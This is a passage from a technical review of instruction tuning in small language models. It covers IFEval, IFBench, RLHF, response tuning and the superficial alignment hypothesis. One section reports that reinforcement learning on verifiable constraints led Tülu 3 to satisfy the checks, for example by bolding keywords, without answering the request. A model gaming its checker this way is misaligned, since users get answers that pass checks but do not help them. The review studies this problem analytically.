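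The teams also measured tuning against different baselines. In their main results, Wei and colleagues gave the untuned model the prompts that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, because they considered untuned models unsuited to natural instructions. The FLAN baseline therefore measures how well a base model performs with a suitable prompt. Webson and colleagues gave the tuned and untuned models identical prompts, so the T0 baseline measures how well a base model responds to an instruction. If Wei and colleagues also used GPT-3 prompts for the baseline in their comparison of sizes, both results could be right, because tuning might make a small model respond better to instructions without making it better than a well-prompted base model.

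The choice of prompt can have an effect this large. When Webson and colleagues removed the instructions from the HellaSwag prompts at test time, the 11-billion-parameter T0's median score rose from 33.7% to 57.9%. Language models already continue passages without being told to, which is all HellaSwag requires, and the instructions seem to have interfered. Commonsense tasks of this type were one of the three groups in FLAN's comparison of model sizes, so they may account for part of the small models' loss.

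Google researchers later reported gains at small sizes with Flan-T5, another set of models built from T5. According to *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of model families, they expanded the training to 1,836 tasks, added examples with written reasoning, and tuned five sizes from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. Because Flan-T5 shares T0's starting point, its gains don't show whether tuning would help a small model pretrained like FLAN's. *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that Flan-T5's scores on four datasets rose with size up to 780 million parameters, and that the three versions below 1 billion did not do very well. This experiment compared tuned models with one another, so it doesn't measure how much the tuning helped.

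### Below half a billion parameters

Comparing a tuned model with an untuned one mixes the effects of practice on many tasks and exposure to instructions. In *Data-Efficiency with a Single GPU*, Albalak, Shrivastava and colleagues (2022) separated these effects for very small models. They used BART, an encoder-decoder model, in two sizes (139 million and 406 million parameters), and a copy of the larger one that had already undergone T0-style tuning. Their 46 tasks all involved dialogue, such as identifying what a speaker wants or writing the next reply. They trained on 40 tasks and tested on the remaining six, then repeated this with two other splits. For each split, they trained one copy of the model with an instruction in every input and another without instructions.

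Practice alone had a large effect. Without any instructions in training, the 406-million-parameter model's accuracy on the held-out classification tasks rose by 20.4 percentage points, a relative gain of 80%. The 139-million-parameter model's rose by about 42% in relative terms. Adding instructions improved performance by only about 2% on average, and the effect varied in direction:

| Model | Classification | Text generation |
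|---|---|---|
| BART, 139M | −1% | +3% |
| BART, 406M | +4% | −2% |
| BART, 406M, with earlier T0-style tuning | 0% | +5% |

Such small and inconsistent differences are weak evidence that instructions helped at all. Albalak and colleagues contrasted their 2% gain with what they described as a loss of about 10% in FLAN for models below 8 billion parameters. However, the 2% is the effect of adding instructions to the practice, whereas FLAN's loss is the combined effect of practice and instructions. The combined effect in the BART experiment was a large gain.

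The most likely reason for this difference is that the BART models were trained and tested on dialogue tasks, while Wei and colleagues deliberately tested their models on different kinds of tasks from those used in training. The results for the copy with earlier T0-style tuning fit this explanation. The data for that tuning consisted almost entirely of classification tasks. Before any training on dialogue, the tuning had raised the copy's accuracy on the classification tasks by 14.5 points, but its score on the generation tasks, which measures overlap with a reference text, by only 0.6. Models of this size seem to improve mainly on tasks that resemble those they were trained on.

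The instructions affected the output, though not always usefully. On one task, choosing the right reply from a list, the 139-million-parameter model's accuracy ranged from 27% to 63% depending on which of ten instructions it received. Three instructions asked the model to replace a special mask token with one of the options, and accuracy with these averaged 39%. The other seven averaged 60.1%. All ten described the same task, so a model that ignored instructions would have done equally well with each. The unfamiliar token lowered this model's accuracy even though the user's request had not changed.

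Albalak and colleagues then trained the smallest model on examples of the test task itself. Including an instruction helped when there were up to 50 examples, but with 100 the model did best without one. The researchers had expected this, because a model with enough examples can learn from them what the task is.

For *CLASS-IT* (2025), Capone, Bondielli and Lenci trained their own, even smaller models, with 100 million and 140 million parameters, on about 91 million words, roughly the amount of language a ten-year-old has encountered. They tuned these models on transcribed conversations, on questions and answers that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated from Simple Wikipedia articles, or on both.

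In one set of tests, the models could be trained further on up to 10,000 examples of each task. At least one tuned version beat the untuned model on every task, but the differences were small and no version was consistently best. Because several tuned versions were compared with one untuned model, the best of them would often score higher by chance. The evidence for tuning on the two datasets one after the other was slightly better, since only the models trained this way scored above the average of all the models on every task.

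The other tests, which involved no further training, showed no clear trend for or against tuning. Capone and colleagues suggest that tuning may push such small models towards conversation and question answering at the expense of their general command of language. That is possible, but many of these tests can't show whether a model has learned to follow instructions, because they don't give it any. They compare the probabilities that the model assigns to two sentences, only one of which is grammatical or plausible, which can reveal damage to other abilities. The models had also seen tens of thousands of times less text than FLAN's base model, so the results may reflect their limited pretraining as much as their size.

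### What RLHF cost the smaller models

The effect of RLHF on benchmark scores also depends on model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) of Anthropic trained models of several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, and averaged their accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and word prediction. When the prompt contained no worked examples, RLHF lowered the average for the small models and raised it for the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues called the drop in the small models' scores severe, and warned that researchers who studied only small models could draw the wrong conclusions about large ones.

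Bai and colleagues thought that large models probably coped better because they forget less of their earlier training when they learn something new, which is similar to FLAN's capacity explanation. When the prompt contained a few worked examples, RLHF left the large models' scores about the same. Perhaps RLHF had helped them work out what kind of answer was wanted when there were no examples, which the examples would have made clear anyway.

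These losses don't contradict the human preference for the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT. A model can give more useful responses even if it has become slightly worse at multiple-choice questions. The training also differed, since OpenAI mixed pretraining text into reinforcement learning and Anthropic did not. These seven tests mostly measure what a model knows, so a falling average is not evidence that a small model has become worse at following instructions.

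### Instructions that a program can check

A more direct approach is to give a model an explicit instruction and check whether the response complies. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts that each combine an ordinary request with one or more instructions a short program can verify. The 25 types of instruction include writing a minimum number of words, using a required keyword, avoiding a forbidden word, answering entirely in capitals, and using no commas.

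Suppose the prompt asks for an email that contains no commas and ends with the exact phrase "P.S. I do like the cake". The model writes an email without commas but puts the last line in bold, which adds asterisks around the phrase. Under strict scoring, the program marks the first instruction as followed but not the second, because the asterisks keep the ending from matching. The response scores 50% at the instruction level but zero at the prompt level, where a prompt counts only if the response follows every instruction in it.

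Strict scoring can thus penalise a response that most people would accept, so IFEval also has a loose score. The program makes eight versions of the response by applying every combination of three changes, which are removing common formatting marks, the first line and the last line. An instruction passes if any version satisfies it. In the example, removing the asterisks makes the ending match, so the email passes on both levels. Loose scoring can be too generous, because a response that exceeds a word limit may pass once the program removes its first line. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict score.

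The prompt-level score is always harder to raise than the instruction-level score. If a model follows each instruction with probability q, independently of the others, its probability of satisfying a prompt with k instructions is q^k. At q = 0.9, it satisfies only 73% of prompts with three instructions. In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions under strict scoring and satisfied 76.9% of the prompts. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, followed 55.8% of the instructions and satisfied 43.1% of the prompts.

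Small models soon caught up. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) gives a 7-billion-parameter chat model an average of 48.5 over the four ways of scoring, the second-best result among models of its size in that comparison. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* by Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) reports that by mid-2025 many leading models scored above 80, including some with as few as 2 billion parameters. Developers don't all report the same version of the score, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but that difference can't explain such a large improvement.

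Better scores on ordinary benchmarks do not guarantee better scores on IFEval. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares methods for selecting a small, high-quality subset of a tuning dataset. These methods raised scores for knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset consistently did better on IFEval. According to the paper, this is because following instructions depends more on covering enough kinds of instruction than on the quality of each example.

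### Constraint types absent from training

IFEval's list of 25 constraint types is public, and developers train on it. Pyatkin and colleagues at AI2 and the University of Washington cite Nvidia's Nemotron-4, whose developers generated training data by attaching IFEval's constraint types to synthetic requests. A model trained this way may do well because it has practised those particular constraints. To test this, the researchers built IFBench, which has 300 prompts with 58 new constraint types.

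The requests come from real chatbot conversations that had not been publicly released. Language model users suggested some of the constraints, and the researchers wrote others to cover skills such as counting and copying. One constraint requires two statements for every question in the response. In another, each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. Others require that every sentence end with an emoji, or that every Nth word be in French.

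Small models scored far lower on IFBench than on IFEval. After SFT and DPO, AI2's 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 81.1 on IFEval and 25.5 on IFBench. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.7 and 31.3. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints, meaning they had learned those constraints without learning the general skill of following instructions.

The gap alone doesn't establish overfitting, because IFBench is also harder. It includes constraints chosen to be challenging, and a person would find it easier to avoid commas than to write only words whose lengths are prime numbers. Much larger models of the time, such as GPT-4.1, also scored below 50. A fairer test of overfitting would vary how familiar the constraints are while keeping their difficulty the same.

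Many constraints contain a number, such as the maximum number of sentences, and Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 with numbers from different ranges. In one version, the training prompts set a limit between 20 and 40 sentences, while the test prompts set one between 1 and 20. This model consistently scored lower on IFEval than one trained on the test range. A model that had simply learned to respect a sentence limit should have lost little from the change. However, training on a wider range that included the test numbers worked as well as training on the test range, and often better, so more varied training did produce a more flexible skill.

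The researchers also left categories of constraint out of the training. The model's IFEval score hardly changed when they omitted constraints on capital letters or format, and it fell most when they omitted those on length or keywords. The small changes may mean that training on some constraints helps with others, or that the model simply kept skills it already had. Before this training, Tülu 3 already met 94% of the format constraints and 83% of those on capitals, compared with 69% of the length constraints.

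### What training on verifiable rewards changed

Pyatkin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train small models directly on such constraints. They wrote 29 new constraint types for training, added the 25 from IFEval, and attached several at a time to ordinary requests. The table shows strict scores for three models that had already been instruction-tuned.

| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
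|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

IFBench scores rose by 15 to 28 points, so training on one set of constraints helped with another. The gap between the two tests narrowed for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 but stayed at about 43 points for Qwen2.5. Tülu 3 improved most on constraints on individual words, where its score rose from 7.0 to 48.1.

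The training and IFBench constraints overlap, however. Both sets include, in almost the same words, an instruction to put a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. One training constraint requires a palindrome, and an IFBench constraint requires ten. Another training task is to copy a span of the prompt by character position, which IFBench repeats with word positions. Many other IFBench constraints have no counterpart in training, but some of the gain comes from types that closely resemble those used in training.

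In a controlled comparison, reinforcement learning clearly outperformed DPO on the familiar constraints of IFEval but only slightly on IFBench. The researchers trained Tülu 3 on the same prompts and checks with either DPO or GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several sampled responses. On IFEval, GRPO scored 89.7 and DPO scored 79.7. On IFBench, GRPO scored 30.6 and DPO scored 29.3.

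The training also lowered Tülu 3's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. When GPT-4.1 ignored the constraints and judged only how well the responses dealt with the request, it rated them lower after the training. In the worst cases, the responses did not address the request at all. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should lower its prices to earn the most profit, and required a minimum length, certain keywords and a number of highlighted sections. The model repeated the keywords in bold and did not attempt the calculation.

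Qwen2.5-7B, a base model trained this way with no earlier instruction tuning, became good at meeting constraints but remained a very poor assistant. It reached 53.7 on IFBench, higher than any of the three models in the table, possibly because it wrote out its reasoning before answering and they did not. But it scored 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.3 on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems on which Tülu 3 scores above 80.

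To discourage this, Pyatkin and colleagues combined the program's reward, V, with the score S that a reward model gave to the whole response:

F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7

F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

F = V if V ≤ 0

A response that meets a constraint now gets a higher reward if it is also a good answer, and a lower one if it is not. With this reward, Tülu 3's AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6 and its IFEval score was still 86.1, but its IFBench score was only 30. About three-quarters of the IFBench gain from the program's reward alone had disappeared. The training settings also changed, which may account for some of the difference. But a difficult constraint is easier to meet in a text that doesn't have to answer anything, and part of the original gain may have come from responses that met the constraint without answering the prompt.

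Results on a variant of IFBench suggest that much of the difficulty can come from having to answer a request and meet a constraint at the same time. In the variant, the conversation already contains an answer, and the user asks the model to rewrite it to meet the constraint. After training on single requests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.7 on this variant and 45.9 on the ordinary version. The Qwen2.5-7B base model, given the same training, scored 50.0 on the variant and 55.8 on the ordinary version, so the pattern does not hold for every model.

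All these IFBench scores date from July 2025, and newer small models may do better. Both benchmarks remain in use. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (August 2026) uses them along with FollowBench, in which a language model judges constraints that a program can't check.

### When habit and instruction agree

A model can pass many of these tests without using the instruction. One IFEval example from Zhou and colleagues is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, with a required answer of fewer than 487 words. The sample response names a person, a place and a year in about a dozen words, and it passes. Almost any model would answer this question briefly without a word limit. The program also doesn't check whether the named person built the rink.

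A simple control would be to remove the constraint from each prompt and count how often the response meets it anyway. If a model meets 30% of the constraints without being asked and 80% when asked, the instructions account for only the 50-point difference. The control score would be close to zero for some constraints, such as avoiding commas, because models rarely write a long answer without them unless asked. A model that does so on request has used the instruction, so high IFEval scores can't come from habit alone. However, responding to that instruction may itself be a habit if the model has practised the constraint thousands of times.

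Nearly all the constraints also concern the form of a response rather than its content. Both benchmarks exclude prompts in which the request and the constraint are incompatible. This makes the test fairer but leaves out cases where a model would have to choose between the two. IFBench keeps a few exceptions, such as a constraint to repeat the request with one word changed and not answer it. A later benchmark, *Inverse IFEval* (2025), concentrates on instructions that go against what models learn in training.

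Held-out tasks have the same limitation, because each dataset's answer key contains the usual answers. Webson and colleagues trained T0 on some prompts that reversed a task, for example by giving the answer and asking for a plausible question. They reported test results only for prompts that used the dataset's original task, since other prompts would not fit the established scores.

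## Experiments that remove or distort the instructions during training

High scores on held-out tasks don't show what a model learned from the instructions in its training data. To find out, several groups have stripped the instructions of meaning, left them out, or trained on one narrow task, and then measured how much worse the tuned model performs. The tuned model is often only slightly worse.

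Such a result has two possible explanations. Tuning may teach only the format of an answer, which the model then fills in by guessing or from habit. In that case, a tuned model should do little better than guessing, and its answers should hardly depend on the instruction. Alternatively, the model may have learned during pretraining to work out what an instruction asks for, but seldom responded with an answer before tuning. Its answers after tuning should then depend on the instruction, even if the tuning data never connected instructions with answers.

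### Stripped definitions and wrong examples

Kung and Peng tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on 756 tasks from Natural Instructions, a public collection, and tested it on 119 others. Each prompt contains a definition of the task, one or two worked examples, and a new input.

In one experiment, they stripped most of the text from the task definitions. For classification tasks, they kept only the permitted labels. For example, one full definition describes a story with two possible middles and instructs the model to answer 1 or 2 to indicate which makes the story incoherent. The stripped version is just "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks that call for free text, they deleted the whole definition. A model trained and tested with stripped definitions scored almost the same as one trained and tested with full definitions, whether it had 10 or 800 training examples per task.

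Another experiment kept the definition but put a wrong answer in the worked example. The example still had the right format, and the model was still trained to produce the correct answer for the new input. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples per task, but with 200, the model trained with correct worked examples did slightly better.

Full definitions did give a slight advantage in classification on a measure that awards partial credit, but some of that advantage was superficial. In one task, the models had to say what a number in a text refers to, and 94% of the correct answers consisted of the label REFERENCE and some words from the text. Neither model got any of those answers exactly right. The model with full definitions received more partial credit because it output REFERENCE 55% of the time, compared with 4% for the other model. Kung and Peng suspected that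 it used the word more often because the definition mentions it eight times.

These results are weaker evidence for the format explanation than they appear, because each experiment left another source of information intact. The prompts with stripped definitions still had two correct worked examples, and the prompts with a wrong example still had a full definition. A person could often work out the task from either. In the story task, the worked examples would have shown whether to choose the coherent middle or the incoherent one. The experiments show that a definition adds little to two good examples, but not that a model would ignore a definition if it had no other information about the task.

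Kung and Peng also trained a 3-billion-parameter T0 with stripped prompts. It scored 60.7, compared with 61.9 when trained with the original prompts. T0's prompts don't normally include worked examples, so the labels and the input must have been enough to identify the task. This is plausible for familiar tasks. For example, two sentences followed by the labels "yes" and "no" suggest that the task is to judge whether one follows from the other, or whether they mean the same thing.

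The best evidence for the format explanation is the earlier comparison with random guessing. With one training example per task, the model nearly always output a permitted label but was hardly more accurate than guessing, at 43% against 42.6%. However, format errors can also lower the score of a model that has some skill at the task. T0 scored 34.0% on the classification tasks in this collection, worse than guessing, because only about 65% of its outputs were permitted labels. When software restricted it to those labels, it scored 51.3%. The same restriction raised the score of the 770-million-parameter model, trained on 10 examples per task, from 44.3% to 47.1%, so that model had learned a little more than the format.

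Another result favours the pretraining explanation. When Kung and Peng put wrong worked examples in the test prompts, every model's score fell, including that of the model trained with wrong examples. The normally trained model's score fell most on tasks such as analogies, where it has to complete "soda : can. water : ?" with "bottle". The models were evidently using the content of the examples. Training with wrong examples would not encourage this, so the habit probably came from pretraining.

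### Evidence from Alpaca

Kung and Peng later ran the test with stripped definitions on LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, and on Alpaca-7B, a version tuned on 52,000 varied instructions and an OpenAI model's responses to them. The prompts included one worked example. Classification scores are accuracy in percent, and generation scores measure overlap with a reference text.

| Model | Classification, full definition | Classification, stripped | Generation, full definition | Generation, stripped |
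|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, trained on these tasks | 59.19 | 56.61 | 48.80 | 45.75 |
| Alpaca-7B, as released | 45.08 | 41.66 | 44.40 | 34.80 |
| Alpaca-7B, trained on these tasks | 59.33 | 56.17 | 48.69 | 45.69 |

Without the definition, the released Alpaca lost 9.6 points on generation, about three times as much as the models trained on the collection. A model that had learned only the format should not have lost this much, so Alpaca was using the definitions to produce its text.

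The rows aren't quite comparable, however. The models trained on the collection were tested with the same kind of definition they saw in training, so those given stripped prompts could learn to do the tasks without the missing information. Alpaca wasn't trained this way, and part of its drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar prompt. It may also have relied more on definitions because its training requests were varied, and a model that ignores the instruction does badly on such requests, as on InstructGPT's customer prompts. Kung and Peng's main results therefore apply to models tuned on collections of standard tasks, and don't necessarily apply to chat models. They tested no model above 7 billion parameters and none trained with RLHF.

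### Training on responses alone

Hewitt and colleagues removed the instructions completely. In what they call response tuning, the SFT loss stays the same, but every response y follows an empty string instead of an instruction:

L_response = − log π(y | empty string)

A model trained on responses alone learns what good responses look like, but not which instruction each one answers. In his blog post *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt says he ran the experiment only as a check during another project and expected the model to produce nonsense. But the model answered ordinary requests fairly well.

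Hewitt and colleagues used two 7-billion-parameter base models and a public set of 1,030 examples. They also gave each base model ordinary instruction tuning on the same examples. A language model judge then compared the responses to general requests, with a correction for length. The table shows each version's win rate, in percent, against its ordinarily tuned counterpart. Equally good models would score 50.

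| Training | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Maths problems only | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems only | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes only | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Short Python programs only | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games only | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Hewitt and colleagues tested several less interesting explanations for the 43% win rate. The prompt format labels the two speakers as user and assistant, which might be enough to make a base model respond like an assistant, but replacing these labels with A and B only lowered Llama-2-7B's win rate to 41.8%. About a tenth of the training responses begin by restating the request, which could indirectly teach the model how responses relate to instructions. Removing these restatements left OLMo-7B's win rate at 43.3%. Pretraining may also have included instruction data, so they tested OLMo-7B,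 whose developers had not deliberately added any.

They then tested whether the base models already connected instructions with their responses. They paired each instruction with its own response and with a good response to some other instruction, and checked which response the model gave a higher probability. For Llama-2-7B, it was the right response 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% after. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. So the base models could match requests to responses as well as the tuned ones, but they seldom wrote the responses because they gave even higher probability to other kinds of text. This strongly supports the pretraining explanation, at least for the ability to tell one request from another.

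*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) reports much the same experiment, run independently on three datasets and four base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Human raters found most of the responses acceptable. For Gemma 2, the acceptance rate was 84% at 2 billion parameters and 90% at 9 billion, and the win rates against ordinary tuning were 37.6% and 40.0%. These differences fit the idea that small base models know less about instructions. But the larger model had also trained on four times as much text, and the gap in win rates is too small to be strong evidence.

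Leaving out the instructions lowered performance more clearly on a test that breaks each instruction into separate requirements. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after ordinary tuning and 69% after response tuning. For Gemma-2-9B the figures were 79% and 74%. One prompt asked for physics questions, each followed by keywords in brackets with semicolons between them. The ordinarily tuned Llama did this, but the response-tuned version put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas. Its answer fit the general request but missed some details of the kind users have to specify when the usual answer won't do.

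An and colleagues also added refusals of dangerous requests to the training responses, again without the requests. In testing, the tuned models refused many dangerous requests and weren't noticeably more likely to refuse harmless ones that looked similar. So they could choose whether to help or refuse based on the request, although the tuning had only shown them examples of each kind of response.

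### Training on one narrow task

The table shows that training a model only on poems did not make it answer with poems or incoherent text. We would expect it to do so if response tuning worked by teaching what good responses look like. When someone asked how US states got their names, the Llama model trained on poems gave an ordinary prose explanation. Only the chess model mostly answered as it was trained to, with the moves of a game.

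Win rates of 10% to 30% are far below parity, so narrow training is a poor substitute for instruction tuning. But its effect was much larger than its content can explain, because a set of poems contains no information about how to answer a geography question. The useful part of the answer must have come from pretraining.

The three handwritten rules described earlier support the same conclusion without any training. With all three, Llama-2-7B had a win rate of 24.4%. This fell to 10.4% without the rule that favours ending the response, to 14.3% without the penalty on repeated words, and to 16.3% without the changes to particular tokens. Hewitt explains that base models tend to run on, copy the formatting of the prompt, or write a reasonable first sentence and then variations on it. The rules suppress these tendencies. He doubts that models trained on a narrow task learn such rules, so the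 experiment shows that a simple change can be enough to make a base model follow instructions, but it doesn't identify the change that tuning makes.

The maths-trained model wrote in the full style of the maths data when a request closely resembled its training problems. On very different requests, it wrote more or less ordinary answers, though it often ended them with four hash signs and a number, as the training solutions do. A request for the opposite sentiment label differs from a normal request by only a few words, so if resemblance triggers a habit, the habit should be hardest to override on such a request.

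### How little training is enough

Hewitt and colleagues took their 1,030 examples from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Meta. *LIMA* proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small number of good examples should be enough for that later training.

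The researchers tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen or handwritten examples, using SFT alone. People compared its responses to 300 prompts with those of other systems, and judged its responses equal or better 65% of the time against an OpenAI model trained with RLHF and 43% of the time against GPT-4. The researchers also examined 50 responses more closely and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt.

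Zhou and colleagues also found that an early version of the model could not reliably produce an answer with a requested structure, such as a summary in bullet points. Adding six examples with structural requirements greatly improved this, and the model could then write a marketing plan with the sections a user had listed, although the data contained no marketing plans. The researchers tried only a few such prompts, but the result suggests that the model already nearly had the ability, since six examples brought it out. It also suggests that general training in answering questions didn't automatically teach the model to respect every kind of requirement, since a thousand good examples had not been enough.

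LIMA offers less evidence about small models. It tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on training sets of different sizes and found that up to 16 times as much data from the same source didn't improve the responses, while more varied prompts did. It used at least 2,000 examples because the results were less stable with 1,000. ChatGPT graded the responses from 1 to 6 for helpfulness, and the description of the top grade mentions headings, bullet points and numbered lists. This scale partly measures format, so scores could level off while the model was still getting better at following instructions.

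Later work has disputed whether tuning on a small amount of data changes a model only superficially. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defined superficial knowledge as whatever a base model can gain when only its last layer, which turns its internal state into token scores, is adjusted. This knowledge accounted for much of the effect of tuning, particularly on safety and toxic language, but reasoning tasks such as maths problems needed deeper changes.

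Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that "superficial" need not mean a change to the last layer. They measure instead how much information it takes to get a given score out of a model:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on task T, using the model, is at least δ }

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for the target score, and P for a program that may contain a prompt, compressed training data or a small set of parameter changes. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers report the shortest programs they found.

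On IFEval, base models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters reached their best scores with programs only slightly longer than 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes), whereas pretraining had used terabytes of text. The researchers' best score for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was 68.5% when they started from the pretrained model and 26.6% when they started from random parameters. A model with no pretraining can therefore pass about a quarter of these checks, which supports the earlier point that a response can meet a constraint by accident.

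The 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 reached 49.6% from its base model and 70.5% after its developers' full post-training. Once a model had this training, adding more than about a kilobyte of information hardly helped. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes a good score possible and post-training makes it easy to get. The 21-point rise suggests that post-training may also add something at this size. However, SmolLM3's post-training included training data for IFEval, so the rise could come from practice on the constraints the test uses.

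This approach also answers an earlier objection from Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), who argued that if a base model already has an ability, a few examples should bring it to its best score, and often they don't. Under the new definition, a model can need little information to reach a good score and much more to reach an excellent one. However, Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't specify how short the program must be or how high the score, so the hypothesis becomes a matter of degree, and it is hard to see what result would refute it.

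A short program can also change more than format. "Give the opposite label" takes only a few words, but it changes every answer. A rule that the instruction overrides the usual answer might be just as short. The small amount of information in tuning could therefore concern either the layout of an answer or obedience to the request.

### Style can mislead the judge

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) show how far a model can improve in style without improving in knowledge in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They tuned models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations. The tuned models stayed on task much better than their base models, and crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

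However, this training lowered scores on Natural Questions, a set of questions about facts found in Wikipedia. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10 and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The style still came to match ChatGPT's almost exactly. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, the most heavily tuned version 81%, and a second answer from ChatGPT itself 83%. In one case, the imitation model's explanation of a machine learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong.

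The result supports the claim that tuning teaches style, but it is mainly about knowledge. A model can follow an instruction perfectly and still get the facts wrong, and Gudibande and colleagues accept that imitation improves how well models follow instructions. They see tuning as a way to get a model to use what it already knows, which is close to the pretraining explanation. Narrow training for a known task worked much better than broad imitation. When they instead trained the models on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, the scores on Natural Questions rose to 22 and 27.

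Their findings about judges matter more for the experiments without instructions. Crowd workers often missed errors in confident, well-organised answers, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends. Hewitt and colleagues also used a language model as the judge. Their response-tuned and ordinarily tuned models were trained on the same responses, so they presumably had much the same style. A judge that gives a lot of weight to style would rate their answers similarly, moving the win rate towards 50% even if one model followed instructions noticeably better. An and colleagues' requirement-by-requirement test is less exposed to this problem, and it did find a gap.

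### Why conflicting instructions remain an open question

The experiments on Natural Instructions best support the format explanation, especially where a tuned model did no better than guessing. The experiments with response tuning, narrow training and handwritten rules favour the pretraining explanation, because the instruction clearly affected the answer even though nothing in the tuning had connected the two. Neither explanation, even if true, is enough to predict what a model does when the instruction asks for something other than the usual answer.

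A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that tuning without instructions multiplies the probability of each response y by a factor g(y), which is large for text that looks like an answer and small for everything else. The new probabilities are

π_new(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · g(y) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales them as before and again cancels for any two responses, y₁ and y₂:

π_new(y₁|x) / π_new(y₂|x) = [ π_base(y₁|x) / π_base(y₂|x) ] · [ g(y₁) / g(y₂) ]

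If both look equally like answers, the last factor is 1 and tuning leaves the ratio unchanged. Suppose a user asks for the opposite sentiment of a favourable review, so the correct answer is "negative". The base model gives "positive" a probability of 0.6% and "negative" 0.2%, with the rest going to text that isn't an answer. If tuning removes all the other text, "positive" rises to 75% and "negative" to 25%. The model now answers in the right form but is wrong three times out of four. If the base probabilities were swapped, the same tuning would produce a model that usually followed the instruction.

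The numbers are invented, and real training doesn't work exactly like this because changing a parameter for one response also affects others. The handwritten rules fit the formula for a one-word answer because they treat "positive" and "negative" alike. In general, training without instructions gives a model no examples of an instruction overriding a habit. If a response-tuned model follows an unusual request, that tendency probably came from the base model.

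The matching test doesn't show whether base models prefer the usual answer or the one the user asked for when the two conflict. It compares the right response with a response to an unrelated request, such as a recipe with a biography, and the topic alone is often enough to tell them apart. With a conflicting instruction, both responses would be about the same topic, and only one would do what the user asked. A base model could score 80% on the matching test and still prefer the usual answer in that case.

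Ordinary instruction tuning can change the ratio between two answers, because each example pairs a response with its instruction. An and colleagues found a gap in meeting requirements, which suggests that these pairs teach a model to pay attention to details. The six structural examples in LIMA suggest the same, though for a much larger model. But a model can usually follow a requested layout without giving up the answer it would otherwise give. To test whether the pairs also teach a small model to give up that answer when instructed, researchers could tune the same base model with and without instructions, then ask both versions for the usual label and for its opposite. None of these studies did so.

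## Early tests with reversed labels and negated prompts

Between 2021 and 2024, researchers tested models with prompts that conflicted with the usual answer. Some wrote misleading instructions, some swapped the labels in worked examples, and some asked for the opposite label or a wrong answer. Larger models did better on some of these tests and worse on others. Newer models have since replaced nearly all the models in these studies.

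### Misleading prompts

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, tested models on entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 prompt templates. Some described the task properly, for example by asking whether the first sentence justifies the second. Others asked about something else, such as whether the text was sports news, or inserted an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes. Webson and Pavlick trained models with 235 million to 11 billion parameters on up to 256 labelled examples for each template.

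The models learned just as fast with the irrelevant remark as with a proper description of the task. Misleading questions had mixed effects. The 3-billion-parameter T0 learned about as well when the prompt asked whether one sentence paraphrased the other, but more slowly when it asked about an unrelated task. Models generally did far worse with no text besides the two sentences, so they weren't ignoring the prompts entirely.

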